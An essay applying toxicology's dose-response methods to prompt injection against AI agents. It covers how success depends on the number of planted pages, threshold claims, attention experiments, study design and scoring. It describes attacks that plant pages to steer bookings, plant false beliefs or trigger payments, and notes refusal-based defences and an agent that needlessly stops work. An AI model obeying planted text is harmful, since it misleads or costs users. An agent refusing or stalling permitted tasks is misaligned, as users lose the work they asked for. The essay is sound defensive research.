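Without mistaken pages, cutting the dose from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the risk by a factor of almost 100, which could easily look like a threshold. With them, the same cut reduces the added risk by a factor of only about ten, as it would if the relationship were linear. If the agent read exactly one planted page in every run, its error rate would rise from 6% to 33%, even though it never relies on just one source, because in the extra cases a mistaken genuine page had already supplied the second source.

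All of this depends on the planted pages adding to the same process as the genuine mistakes. If the ordinary errors had a different source, such as the agent misreading dates, they would raise the baseline error rate without helping the attacker, and the curve would stay nearly flat at low doses. Recording only the total error rate at one dose would not distinguish these cases.

The argument is persuasive for false beliefs. Zhan and colleagues' agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time when no passages were planted. Some of those errors presumably came from weak or misleading evidence, and planted passages add more of it, so the agents must already have been close to a wrong verdict on some claims.

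An agent will almost never take an action chosen by the attacker, such as sending a payment to a particular account, by accident, so B is close to zero and the slope there may be too. Some background remains, though, because agents already obey text they find in files when they follow legitimate instructions in project files and shared documents. An agent might therefore be more likely to obey a payload if the file is full of genuine instructions.

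### Repair, adaptation and several hits

The main biological argument for thresholds is that the body can repair broken DNA, and that damaged cells often self-destruct before they can turn into tumours. In 2005, the French academies of science and medicine cited such defences when they questioned the linear model for doses below 100 mSv, and even more strongly below 10 mSv.

Paracetamol shows how a defence can create something very close to a threshold. The liver turns a small part of the drug into a poison, then neutralises it with glutathione. At normal doses, the liver has enough glutathione to do this. After a large overdose, the glutathione runs out and the poison starts to destroy liver cells.

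A defence has to be complete to produce a strict threshold. If cells repair 99% of the damage at every dose, the remaining 1% is still proportional to the dose, and the line is only less steep. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, used this reasoning in a rule it proposed in July 2026. It noted that a cancer threshold would require DNA repair to be totally effective at doses below it, or a single track of radiation to be unable to have any effect. It also cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which found that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv. The annual limit for US radiation workers is 50 mSv.

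Mechanisms that need several hits don't produce a true threshold either. If a harm requires three independent hits and a dose delivers an average of 0.01 hits, the chance of harm is about one in six million. An experiment would almost certainly miss a risk that small, so the dose works well as a practical threshold, but the probability is still above zero.

Both ideas carry over to agents. A filter that misses 5% of payloads, however many there are, works like repair with a fixed failure rate. It makes the curve less steep but creates no threshold. A monitor that can check only twenty documents per run is more like the liver, and might catch every payload until the twenty-first document arrives. An agent can also have a strict threshold by construction. If ordinary code blocks a payment unless two separately approved records agree, and the attacker can write to only one of them, then adding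 more text to that record won't get the payment through. The evidence for this threshold is the code, and 3,000 failed attacks would only test that code for bugs.

Accepted thresholds can also change, because a threshold based on observations partly reflects how thoroughly people have looked for effects. Radiation can cloud the lens of the eye, and regulators have long treated this as a threshold effect. According to the NRC, the International Commission on Radiological Protection now puts the nominal threshold at half a gray. Growing evidence points to damage at lower doses than researchers had estimated, and some research suggests that cataracts occur at random, as cancer does.

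### Could a small dose help?

Hormesis means that a small dose of something harmful is beneficial, rather than merely harmless as in a threshold model. For example, mild damage might switch on defences that repair more than that damage. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has argued for decades that this pattern is common. *The Hormetic Dose-Response Model Is More Common than the Threshold Model in Toxicology* (Calabrese and Baldwin, 2003) collected results at doses where the original studies had detected no harm. If those doses had no effect, responses should have fallen above and below the controls equally often, but responses above were about two and a half times as common.

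This is a serious challenge to a flat line below the threshold, but how the doses were chosen could explain some of it. When a control group happens to do badly, harm is harder to detect, so more of that study's doses qualify as harmless, and they all look better than the controls. A response above the controls is also not always a benefit, because faster growth can be good for a plant but bad for a person with a tumour.

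The NRC received three petitions in 2015 to drop the linear model, largely on the grounds of hormesis. It denied them in 2021, saying that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for radiation rules.

An agent could show hormesis if a clumsy payload led it to check every source more carefully, so that it made fewer mistakes than with nothing planted. Zhan and colleagues' data show no sign of this, since one planted passage raised the error rate of all five agents. Shares smaller than one in ten remain untested, and detecting a drop in the error rate from 8% to 7% would take about 11,000 runs in each group. Hormesis is impossible for an action that never occurs without an attack, because its rate can't fall below zero.

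### Where US rules stood in 2026

The science of thresholds has become a political matter in the United States. An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that exposures must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, a nuclear plant must make reasonable efforts to reduce doses even when they are already below the dose limit. The order suggested "determinate" limits instead, which are fixed and carry no duty to reduce doses further.

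The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement. The NRC's July proposal would also drop it and would require set precautions as doses approach the limits. The NRC objected to ALARA because companies and inspectors had pushed for ever smaller doses without a reasonable stopping point. Yet the proposal keeps the linear model. The NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for use.

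The limits themselves would mostly stay the same, as McDermott reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), although the proposal lets operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Pappas warned in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026) that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. The rule was still a proposal in late August, when Brumfiel wrote *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

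In its January 2025 assessment of formaldehyde, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a cancer risk per unit of air concentration, which implies some risk at any level. That December, EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed a threshold approach instead. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and nose, and EPA reasons that keeping concentrations low enough to prevent irritation will also prevent cancer, so a separate numerical estimate of cancer risk is unnecessary. One of the agency's advisory committees had favoured this approach, and many of its members thought that formaldehyde causes cancer mainly by a route other than direct damage to DNA. EPA still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk to health.

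California's environmental health agency, OEHHA (2026), objected to dropping the linear estimate and said the revision was not based on new science. A comment published by the University of California, San Francisco, criticised the draft for assuming no cancer risk below a certain level. Both sides had the same animal and human studies but disagreed about the mechanism, which usually decides a threshold dispute when the data cannot settle it.

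### An agent can be run again

Variation between individuals is another reason not to read thresholds from a curve, and researchers who study agents have a great advantage over toxicologists in dealing with it. Under the tolerance model described earlier, a population's curve can be smooth even if each animal has a strict threshold, called its tolerance. The population has a strict threshold only if every member does and the tolerances don't extend down towards zero. Testing more animals will tend to turn up a more sensitive one.

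A toxicologist can't measure each animal's tolerance directly. An animal that has died at one dose can't be tested at another, and one that has survived may have been weakened or made more tolerant by the first dose. So the experiment produces one yes or no per animal, and the individual curves remain theoretical.

A researcher can reset an agent to the same files, the same user request and an empty memory, then run the task with one payload, with two and so on, as many times as the budget allows. This lets the researcher measure the dose at which an attack on a single task switches from failure to success, which can't be observed in a poisoned animal.

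Running each of 20 tasks five times, at a dose where half of all runs succeed, is enough to separate the two extreme cases. If every task has a fixed tolerance, each will give the same result all five times. If every run instead has a 50% chance of success, only about one of the 20 tasks will do so. Real tasks will probably fall between these extremes, and estimating where takes more runs.

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same task with the same payloads can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A single task then has a success rate at each dose, and its switching point becomes a range of doses. If the rate climbs from 2% to 98% between three and four payloads, it seems fair to call this a practical threshold. If it climbs from 20% to 80% between one and ten payloads, the task has no meaningful switching point.

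Turning the randomness off, so that the model always takes the most probable token, can create a threshold that isn't there. Suppose the decision comes down to one token, and the probability of the bad choice is 10%, 25%, 45%, 60% and 80% with one to five payloads. With randomness on, the attack succeeds at those rates. With it off, the attack always fails with one, two or three payloads and always succeeds with four or five. The model's probabilities change gradually, and the jump comes from the rule for picking tokens. The jump is real for anyone who deploys the agent with those settings, but it is poor evidence about how the model processes the payloads.

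Turning randomness off also removes the benefit of repetition, because every rerun gives nearly the same answer. A researcher can restore variation by changing irrelevant details, such as names or the order of files, so that the results describe a family of similar tasks. If one wording succeeds at three payloads, fails at four and succeeds again at five, these changes will show whether the pattern is specific to that wording.

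Even with resets, observing zero successes doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. A task that fails 100 times out of 100 with two payloads may still have a success rate of 3%. But resets can settle whether a smooth average hides individual tasks that switch abruptly, a question toxicologists have had to argue about without data.

### A threshold in attention

A researcher with access to a model's internals can also look for a threshold there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim to have found one in *IterInject*. They studied Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, on 90 attacks from a standard set of agent tasks. The injection succeeded in 28 attacks, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32.

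Chen and colleagues base their explanation on attention, the mechanism that weights each earlier token's influence on the current one. The weights add up to one. In successful attacks, the payload received more attention between layers 31 and 47. They argue that the payload competes for attention in these layers and that the model switches from refusal to compliance once a critical level is passed.

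Part of the evidence offered for a threshold is that the model was confident in both successes and failures and uncertain in the partial cases. A smooth curve would produce the same pattern, because a model with a 2% or 98% chance of complying is confident and one near 50% is uncertain. Sorting the cases by outcome then puts the uncertain ones in the partial group.

The experiments that changed the model's attention are more informative. One of them blocked the last token from attending to the payload in five layers of the zone, which stopped 9 of the 28 successful attacks. Doing the same in earlier layers stopped 4, and in later layers 3. The zone may well matter, but the gap between 9 and 4 could be due to chance. And if compliance required a critical level of attention in this zone, cutting it to zero should have stopped nearly all the attacks, but 19 still worked. The payload may have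 influenced the decision through other layers or tokens.

Another experiment turned the payload's attention up or down by adding a number, the bias, to its score before the model converted scores to weights:

| Bias | Failed attacks that began to work | Partial attacks that began to work |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 of 32 | 1 of 30 |
| +2 | 7 of 32 | 2 of 30 |
| +5 | 8 of 32 | 7 of 30 |
| +10 | 15 of 32 | 12 of 30 |

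The last column rises almost linearly, by between one and two attacks per unit of bias, though Chen and colleagues see "a sharp nonlinear transition" in the partial cases. More than half of the attacks in both groups still failed at a bias of +10, which multiplies the payload's raw weight by about 22,000. Each attack could have its own threshold, and a spread of thresholds would produce a smooth rise like this one. Testing this would require plotting individual attacks over many small steps of bias, with repeated runs at each step.

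None of these tests varied the number of payloads, so they don't measure a threshold in dose, but the mechanism suggests what one might look like. If each payload has the same raw weight w and everything else in the context has a total weight G, then n payloads receive a share of attention equal to nw/(nw + G). This share rises smoothly and flattens, like a Hill curve with h = 1. If G is 20 times w and the agent follows the payloads once their share reaches 20%, five payloads would be enough and four would not. A longer document would raise G, so more payloads would be needed. This prediction is testable, but one model is too little evidence to expect it to hold.

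### Sudden abilities and the choice of measure

AI researchers have had a similar dispute about thresholds in model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance but larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because researchers could not have predicted them from the results of smaller models.

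Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, one of which required the answer to match the correct text exactly. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the same models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

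An attack that needs several correct steps would create the same illusion. Suppose an attacker's goal takes ten steps, and each extra payload makes the agent a little more likely to carry out each one:

| Payloads | Chance of following each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |

The values in the middle column form a straight line. Those in the last column would look like a threshold at around three payloads in any experiment with 100 runs per dose. The relationship is smooth on one scale and abrupt on another, like the power law for many-shot prompts.

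Defenders of emergence had two good answers. The first is that the strict score is often the one that matters. Jason Wei pointed out in 2023 that an arithmetic answer with most of its digits right is still wrong. An attacker who gets an agent to follow nine steps out of ten may likewise gain nothing, so the strict score in the last column is the right guide to losses at the doses tested. But it can mislead about safety margins, because an agent given two payloads appears almost immune when it already follows most of the steps.

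Some jumps remain even under smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level and then improved, even with continuous scores. So the choice of measure explains many sudden jumps but probably not all of them. "Stayed at chance" means only that any improvement was too small for those tests to detect.

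An easy precaution in agent experiments is to record full success and finer scores from the same runs, such as the number of completed steps or the model's probability of making the bad tool call. If either finer score rises well before the first full success, the apparent threshold comes from the measure. If the finer scores also stay at their minimum and then jump within single tasks, the case for a practical threshold is much stronger. None of the agent experiments described so far has reported such a jump.

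## How should a study of payload volume be designed and analysed?

Toxicologists long ago developed methods that avoid most of the gaps in the agent experiments, and software makes some of these methods easier to use.

Suppose an AI agent reads web pages, recommends a hotel and books it. An attacker plants pages that praise one hotel, and the attack succeeds if the agent books it. The true success rate follows a Hill curve with a floor of 2%, a ceiling of 70%, an ED50 of 8 payloads and a Hill coefficient of 2. The floor is above zero because the agent sometimes picks this hotel with nothing planted. The researcher doesn't know these four values and wants to estimate them.

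| Payloads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 2% | 3% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 56% | 66% | 69% |

### Choosing the doses

The researcher has to state the dose unit first. Here the unit is one planted page of about 200 tokens, so the researcher can also report each dose in tokens and as a share of the pages.

Two studies of the same agent could reach different conclusions because they tested different doses. A study that tested only zero, one and two payloads would find rates near 2%, 3% and 6%. With 100 runs at each dose, chance could explain those differences, and the researcher might report a threshold above two payloads. If the study instead tested only 16, 32 and 64 payloads, it would find rates near 56%, 66% and 69%, and the researcher might report that the attack had saturated.

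Doubling the dose at each step avoids this problem with few doses, because seven doses above zero cover a 64-fold range. It also provides enough dose groups to test the fitted curve. According to EPA's 2012 guidance on benchmark doses, a curve normally can't have more shape parameters than the study has dose groups. A Hill curve with a floor and a ceiling has four parameters. An experiment with zero, one, three and five payloads has only four groups, so the curve can usually pass through every point, and a perfect fit would not be evidence that the curve is right.

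Choosing doses well can improve precision more than adding runs. EPA describes a simulation of animal studies in which the most precise designs had two dose groups with responses above background, one of them near the small increase in risk the study was meant to locate. In those designs, raising the group size from 10 to 20 litters made almost no difference. The worst designs had only one group above background, and its response was far higher than that small increase. For the hotel agent, a pilot with 20 runs per dose would show roughly where the curve bends, and the main study could add doses of three and six payloads there.

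If every dose above zero gives nearly the same high response, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B in the fact-checking experiment, most of the rise lies below the lowest nonzero dose, and no formula can recover its shape. A researcher can't plant less than one page, but can test lower doses by using shorter payloads or a smaller share of adversarial content.

### Tasks, payloads and controls

Every task should run at every dose, with the agent reset between runs. Otherwise the tasks at high doses might be easier to attack than those at low doses. The payload sets should also be nested, so that the four payloads at one dose include the two from the dose below. Any change between two doses then comes from adding payloads, not from drawing a stronger set. One study nested its sets of one, three and five planted passages in this way.

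Nesting can distort the results if the same persuasive page always comes first, because every curve will then rise steeply at one payload and flatten, whatever the effect of volume. The researcher should therefore draw a new random order of payloads for each task. The researcher should also randomise the payloads' positions among the other pages, because an agent may never reach the last page.

The hardest choice is whether to replace genuine pages with planted ones or add the planted pages to the genuine ones. Replacing pages keeps the prompt length constant but removes more true evidence as the dose rises. Adding them preserves that evidence but lengthens the prompt, by about 12,800 tokens at 64 payloads.

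One solution is to reserve 64 slots beside a fixed set of 64 genuine pages. At a dose of eight, eight slots hold payloads and the other 56 hold harmless pages of the same length. At a dose of zero, all 64 hold harmless pages. This keeps the total length and the genuine evidence the same at every dose. The harmless pages should be about travel but give no reason to prefer any hotel, because otherwise they would also be evidence.

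Toxicologists use a similar control, called a vehicle control. If they dissolve a chemical in corn oil, they give the control animals only the oil. When a study also has untreated animals, EPA gives the vehicle control as its example of which control to choose. A researcher testing an agent can run both kinds of control, and the difference between them shows the effect of the extra text alone.

In this design, the number of payloads and their share of the pages still rise together. To separate them, the researcher could repeat a few doses with twice as many genuine and harmless pages. Eight payloads among 128 pages should succeed about as often as 16 among 256 if the share matters, and about as often as eight among 256 if the number matters. When a retriever has a fixed number of slots, planted text pushes out genuine text, so a study of that system should use replacement even though it mixes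 two effects.

A second set of runs should repeat one payload instead of using different ones. If eight copies work no better than one, but eight different pages work much better, then the number of pages is mostly a measure of variety. The experiments with copies suggest that this will often happen.

A study should run all the doses in the same period and in random order. In one study, outcomes for 8 of 72 questions changed between batches after a restart, while the paired test could detect an effect as small as five questions. If the controls had run in one batch and the attacks in another, the restart alone could have looked like an effect. The same could happen if a company updated the model halfway through a study.

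### What to record in each run

The log should show which payloads entered the model's context, at which step, and whether the software truncated any. The researcher can then plot success against the internal dose as well as the applied dose.

Plotting attack success against the internal dose (the number of payloads the agent reads) can mislead, because the researcher sets only the applied dose (the number placed in the environment). An agent that finds a request difficult may open more pages, read more payloads and also make more mistakes. Attack success would then rise with the internal dose even if the extra payloads had no effect. A smaller experiment that puts a fixed number of payloads directly into the context would avoid this problem.

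The researcher should record several outcomes separately for each run. For the hotel agent, the action is a booking in the log of tool calls, and the false belief is a planted claim that the agent repeats as fact. The agent might do either without the other. An abstention is a run in which the agent makes no booking and gives no recommendation. The researcher should also record whether the user got a suitable hotel.

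To measure persistence, the researcher removes the planted pages, starts a new session with whatever the agent saved, and makes a similar request. The result depends on the scoring method. In Kaplanski's short-memory loop, the stricter measure of lasting change was about 16% when the software scored the last 4,000 characters of the conversation. At 400 tokens, it was 27% when the software scored only the final reply. Researchers should choose one of these scoring methods before seeing the results.

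### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends mostly on the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. The table shows how many independent runs each group needs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a dose from zero with the usual two-sided 5% test:

| Comparison with nothing planted | Success rates | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| One payload | 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| Two payloads | 2% and 6% | 380 |
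| Four payloads | 2% and 16% | 65 |
| Eight payloads | 2% and 36% | 20 |

These numbers hold only if every run provides new information, but repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Toxicologists face the same problem when they dose pregnant animals. Pups from one litter respond alike, so ten pups from one mother provide less evidence than ten pups from ten mothers. More and colleagues warn that ignoring this grouping understates the uncertainty, and they recommend the beta-binomial distribution for yes-or-no outcomes.

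A within-task correlation measures how alike the runs of a task are. It is 0 if one run says nothing about the next and 1 if all runs of a task agree. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the number of runs has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 3,800 runs per group become about 14,000, spread over 1,400 tasks. Adding runs to a small set of tasks soon stops helping. At this correlation, 50 tasks provide no more information than about 167 independent runs, however many times the researcher runs each task.

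The factor of 3.7 applies when each group has its own tasks. If the same tasks run at both doses, much of the variation between tasks cancels out. The factor becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′, where ρ′ is the correlation between runs of the same task at different doses. If ρ′ is also 0.3, the factor falls to 0.7, and about 2,700 runs per dose are enough. If ρ′ is 0.2, the factor is 1.7. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to run every task at every dose, although they need a pilot to estimate either correlation.

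Running many tasks two or three times each is usually better than running a few tasks a hundred times each. However, a study of whether individual tasks switch abruptly needs many runs of each task. One sensible plan is to run a large set of tasks two or three times at every dose and a small, randomly chosen subset 50 times.

### Fitting the curve

The usual way to fit a curve is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed results most probable. If a dose produces 6 successes in 100 runs and the curve gives a rate of P there, that dose contributes:

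6 × ln P + 94 × ln(1 − P)

Software adds up these contributions over all the doses and adjusts the floor, ceiling, ED50 and Hill coefficient until the total is as large as possible. The fit uses the actual counts, so a dose with 1,000 runs has more influence than one with 50. The software can use a beta-binomial likelihood instead to allow for similarity between runs of the same task.

The ceiling needs attention because the standard toxicology curves for yes-or-no outcomes don't include it as a parameter. More and colleagues set it to 100% in all eight of their curves. A 100% ceiling may be reasonable for a poison, but it would badly distort the results for the hotel agent. If a researcher did the same number of runs at each dose, kept the floor at 2% and set the ceiling to 100%, the best-fitting Hill curve would have an ED50 of about 19 and a Hill coefficient of about 1. It would predict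 a success rate of 6% at one payload, where the true rate is 3%, and 79% at 64 payloads, where the true rate is 69%. The researcher would also lose the evidence that the curve is steep.

The floor causes different problems. Toxicologists often remove it with Abbott's correction, named after an entomologist who had to allow for insects that would have died without any insecticide:

corrected rate = (measured rate − floor) / (1 − floor)

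At eight payloads, this correction lowers the hotel agent's rate from 36% to 34.7%. The correction matters more when the floor is high. If an agent gives wrong answers in 30% of runs with nothing planted and in 50% with one payload, the corrected rate is 20/70, or 29%.

If the payload never corrects a mistake, it spoiled 29% of the runs that would otherwise have gone right. Concluding that it is strong enough to mislead the agent in 29% of all runs also requires assuming that the attack and the ordinary mistakes are independent, meaning that the payload works equally often whether or not the agent would have been wrong anyway. If the agent is easiest to mislead on questions it already gets wrong, the payload could be strong enough in up to 50% of runs. If the payload works only on the other questions, the figure is 20%.

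Correcting for an independent floor assumes that ordinary mistakes arise separately from the effect of planted content. The argument for a straight line at low doses assumes instead that planted content adds to the process behind those mistakes, so an analysis that corrects for an independent floor and then uses this argument contradicts itself. Repeated runs at zero dose can help by showing which tasks have high floors and whether the attack works better on those tasks.

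Estimating the floor together with the rest of the curve is usually better than subtracting it first. If the agent picks the attacker's hotel in 2 of 100 control runs, the true floor could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, but subtraction treats it as exactly 2%. The EPA advises fixing the floor at zero only when the outcome clearly can't occur without exposure.

Two methods allow for differences between tasks. A mixed model gives each task its own susceptibility and estimates the spread along with the curve. Its curve usually describes a typical task and is steeper than the average over all tasks, so a paper has to state which of the two it shows. A task-level bootstrap draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together. Refitting the curve to thousands of these samples gives a spread of estimates, which measures the uncertainty. One analysis resampled 125 units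 rather than 150 separate questions because some questions came in blocks.

A trend test doesn't require fitting a curve. He used Page's test, which ranks the doses within each question from least to most successful. If dose had no effect, the ranks for each of his three doses would add up to about 300 over the 150 questions. The actual sums were 280.5, 297 and 322.5 for one, three and five passages. But a trend test can't distinguish a straight line from a plateau or a threshold, and it can miss a rise followed by a fall.

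### Comparing and averaging curves

EPA suggests rejecting formulas whose misfit would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, then comparing the rest with Akaike's information criterion (AIC). AIC combines a measure of misfit with a penalty for each parameter, so a lower score is better. EPA also recommends checking the fit on a graph, because a curve can pass the test overall and still fit poorly at low doses, which usually matter most.

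A small difference in AIC is a poor reason to discard a curve. One common rule gives each curve a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its AIC and the lowest AIC. If two curves are compared and their AICs differ by two, the worse one still gets 27% of the weight. Model averaging combines the estimates from both curves, so the final uncertainty includes doubt about which curve is right.

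More and colleagues recommend Bayesian model averaging, which gives each curve a prior probability, updates it with the data, and combines the curves' estimates in a mixture weighted by the updated probabilities. Aerts (2026), in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, reports a small, poorly designed study in which the bootstrap intervals changed greatly with the number of resamples, while the Bayesian ones stayed stable. Stable intervals can still be inaccurate, though, and with so little data the result can depend heavily on the prior.

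Averaging also can't help if every curve in the set is wrong in the same way. The standard toxicological set contains only curves that keep rising to 100%, so it would suit an attack that levels off at 70% or falls at high doses poorly. For agents, the set should include curves whose maximum is estimated from the data and at least one that can fall at high doses. EPA generally advises against adding a threshold parameter, because most data fit well without one and readers easily mistake it for a real threshold.

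Sometimes a different process determines the response at the highest doses. In a study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, the female rats given the highest dose had all died by week 69 and had fewer tumours than those given lower doses, presumably because they died too early to develop them. An agent might similarly run out of context before it can book anything. More and colleagues accept leaving out such a dose when there is evidence of another effect. The EPA also allows this when no available curve fits and the low doses are the ones that matter, but it asks for results with and without the omitted dose.

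### From the no-observed-adverse-effect level to the benchmark dose

For decades, toxicologists summarised a study by its no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which they detected no harm. The NOAEL depends on which doses the researchers chose and how many animals they used, so it is not a true threshold. Harm is harder to detect in a small study, so the NOAEL tends to be higher and the substance looks safer. EPA cites simulations and reanalyses in which the true response at the NOAEL was on average 5% to 20% above the controls.

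In 1984, Crump proposed the benchmark dose as an alternative. The researcher chooses a small increase in risk, fits a curve to all the data, and finds the dose at which the curve reaches that increase. According to the documentation for EPA's modelling software, the aim is a starting point that depends less on the study's design. Regulators normally use the lower confidence limit on that dose, so greater uncertainty gives a lower, more cautious value.

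The increase is usually an extra risk of 10%, meaning 10% of the cases that would not have occurred anyway. With the hotel agent's floor of 2%, this corresponds to a success rate of 11.8%, which the true curve reaches at 3.3 payloads. The table shows roughly what studies of different sizes would typically report, if they used all eight doses, independent runs and the right formula:

| Runs per dose | NOAEL | Lower limit of the benchmark dose |
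|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 payloads | 1.9 payloads |
| 100 | 2 payloads | 2.5 payloads |
| 400 | 1 payload | 2.9 payloads |
| 4,000 | None | 3.1 payloads |

The smallest study gives the highest NOAEL, four payloads, although the attack succeeds 16% of the time at that dose. As the study grows, the NOAEL falls until even one payload has a detectable effect. The lower limit of the benchmark dose instead rises towards the true value of 3.3.

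A benchmark dose also reflects the steepness of the curve, which an ED50 ignores. For a Hill curve with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, a 10% risk falls at:

benchmark dose = ED50 × (1/9)^(1/h)

With an ED50 of ten payloads, this gives 1.1 payloads if h = 1 and 5.8 if h = 4. Two agents with the same ED50 can therefore differ by a factor of about five in the low doses that a defender cares about.

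The benchmark dose is not a safe dose. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* repeats Slob's point that the benchmark dose and the NOAEL both have a small true effect. The researcher chooses the size of the effect at a benchmark dose, but the size of the effect at a NOAEL is unknown.

Studies of agents also need not use 10%. EPA uses it for standard reporting because it is near the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect. Researchers can run an agent far more times than they can test animals, so they can detect smaller effects, and a 10% chance of an unauthorised payment would be far too high for most purposes. For the hotel agent, the dose that gives an extra risk of 1% is just under one payload, so even an attack with a single payload would exceed it. A lower limit far below the lowest tested dose depends mostly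 on the chosen formula, so the researcher should test more low doses before relying on it.

### How scoring and refusals change a curve

If a judge's error rates are the same at every dose, scoring errors change the curve's floor and ceiling but not its ED50 or Hill coefficient, because the measured success rate is a linear function of the true rate. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. The hotel agent's measured floor would be 6.7% instead of 2%, and its ceiling 64.5% instead of 70%.

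Errors that vary with dose are much more dangerous. Suppose the agent notices the planted pages and names the attacker's hotel in a warning to the user. A keyword search would count that warning as a successful attack. If warnings became more common with more planted pages, the measured attack success rate would rise even though the agent was getting better at resisting.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar error when they tested harmful requests translated into rarely used languages. Their keyword check counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. They read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No scorer was always the strictest. For attacks that wrapped the request in a science-fiction story, a trained classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while a language model with written criteria counted 56. A researcher should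 therefore use the same scorer at every dose, including zero, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand at each.

Refusals can change the whole shape. Suppose the hotel agent makes no booking more and more often as planted pages accumulate, but follows the original curve whenever it does make one:

| Payloads | No booking | Attacker's hotel, among bookings | Attacker's hotel, among all runs | Another hotel, among all runs |
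|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 20% | 36% | 29% | 51% |
| 16 | 33% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| 32 | 50% | 66% | 33% | 17% |
| 64 | 67% | 69% | 23% | 10% |

The attack's success rate levels off when measured as a share of completed bookings. As a share of all runs, it peaks at 16 payloads and then falls by more than a third, because fewer runs end in a booking. The user's chance of getting a hotel the attacker didn't choose also keeps falling, to 10% at 64 payloads, so the drop in attack success doesn't show that the agent recovers at high doses. These doses would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working.

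Both success rates are valid. The rate among all runs measures how often the attacker gets the booking, and the rate among bookings measures how far the user can trust a booking the agent has made. Selection can bias the second rate, because an agent may refuse mostly on the tasks where it is easiest to mislead, so the bookings that remain at high doses would come from tasks where it is harder to mislead. Publishing the counts for every outcome lets readers calculate both rates.

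A defence can produce a low attack success rate in the same way. In He's experiment, some of the defences that worked by refusing also lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on questions with nothing planted. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, describe a subtler failure in agents trained to resist injections. One such agent, asked to change a password, stopped to ask the user for a verification code that it could have retrieved with its own tools. An agent that stops early gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so its attack success rate falls, but it leaves the user's task unfinished.

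Dhouib and colleagues report how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. On one benchmark, their training method cut attack success against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. Task completion rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack and fell by one point without an attack. Together, these results are much better evidence of resistance than the 1.0% alone, because the agent was still completing tasks. A dose-response study should plot task completion alongside attack success at every dose.

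### A reporting checklist

- **Dose:** the unit, every dose including zero, the length of each payload, and its share of the material
- **Payloads:** whether they were identical or varied, nested or drawn afresh, and how the researcher chose their positions
- **Controls:** results with harmless text of equal length and with no added text, and whether payloads replaced genuine documents or joined them
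- **Exposure:** the internal dose in each run, beside the applied dose
- **Sample:** the number of tasks, the runs per task at each dose, and the within-task correlation
- **Outcomes:** counts of actions, false beliefs, abstentions, completed tasks and lasting effects at every dose
- **Scoring:** the exact definition of success, the treatment of refusals, and the scorer's error rate at low and high doses
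- **Curve:** all the formulas tried, the estimated floor and ceiling, the definition of ED50, and any doses left out
- **Low doses:** the benchmark dose with its chosen increase in risk and lower limit, and the smallest effect the study could have detected

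## What can a fitted curve be used for, and where does the comparison with poisons fail?

A developer can use an agent's fitted curve to choose between defences, decide how much untrusted text the agent may read, and estimate the risk for untested doses or models. Toxicologists and pharmacologists use their curves in much the same ways. But unlike a chemical, an attacker can respond to a safety measure.

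### Comparing defences

Pharmacologists classify antagonists, drugs that block a receptor, by how they change the dose-response curve of an agonist, a drug that activates it. A competitive antagonist occupies the same site as the agonist, so a large enough dose of agonist displaces it. The curve shifts to higher doses but still reaches the same maximum. Other antagonists lower the maximum, and *In vitro pharmacology* explains that no amount of agonist can completely overcome their block. *Isolation and Characterization of Two Postsynaptic Neurotoxins From Indian Cobra (Naja Naja)* describes both kinds in the venom of one snake. In chick muscle, one toxin shifted the curve for carbachol, a chemical that makes muscle contract, without changing its maximum, while the other lowered the maximum.

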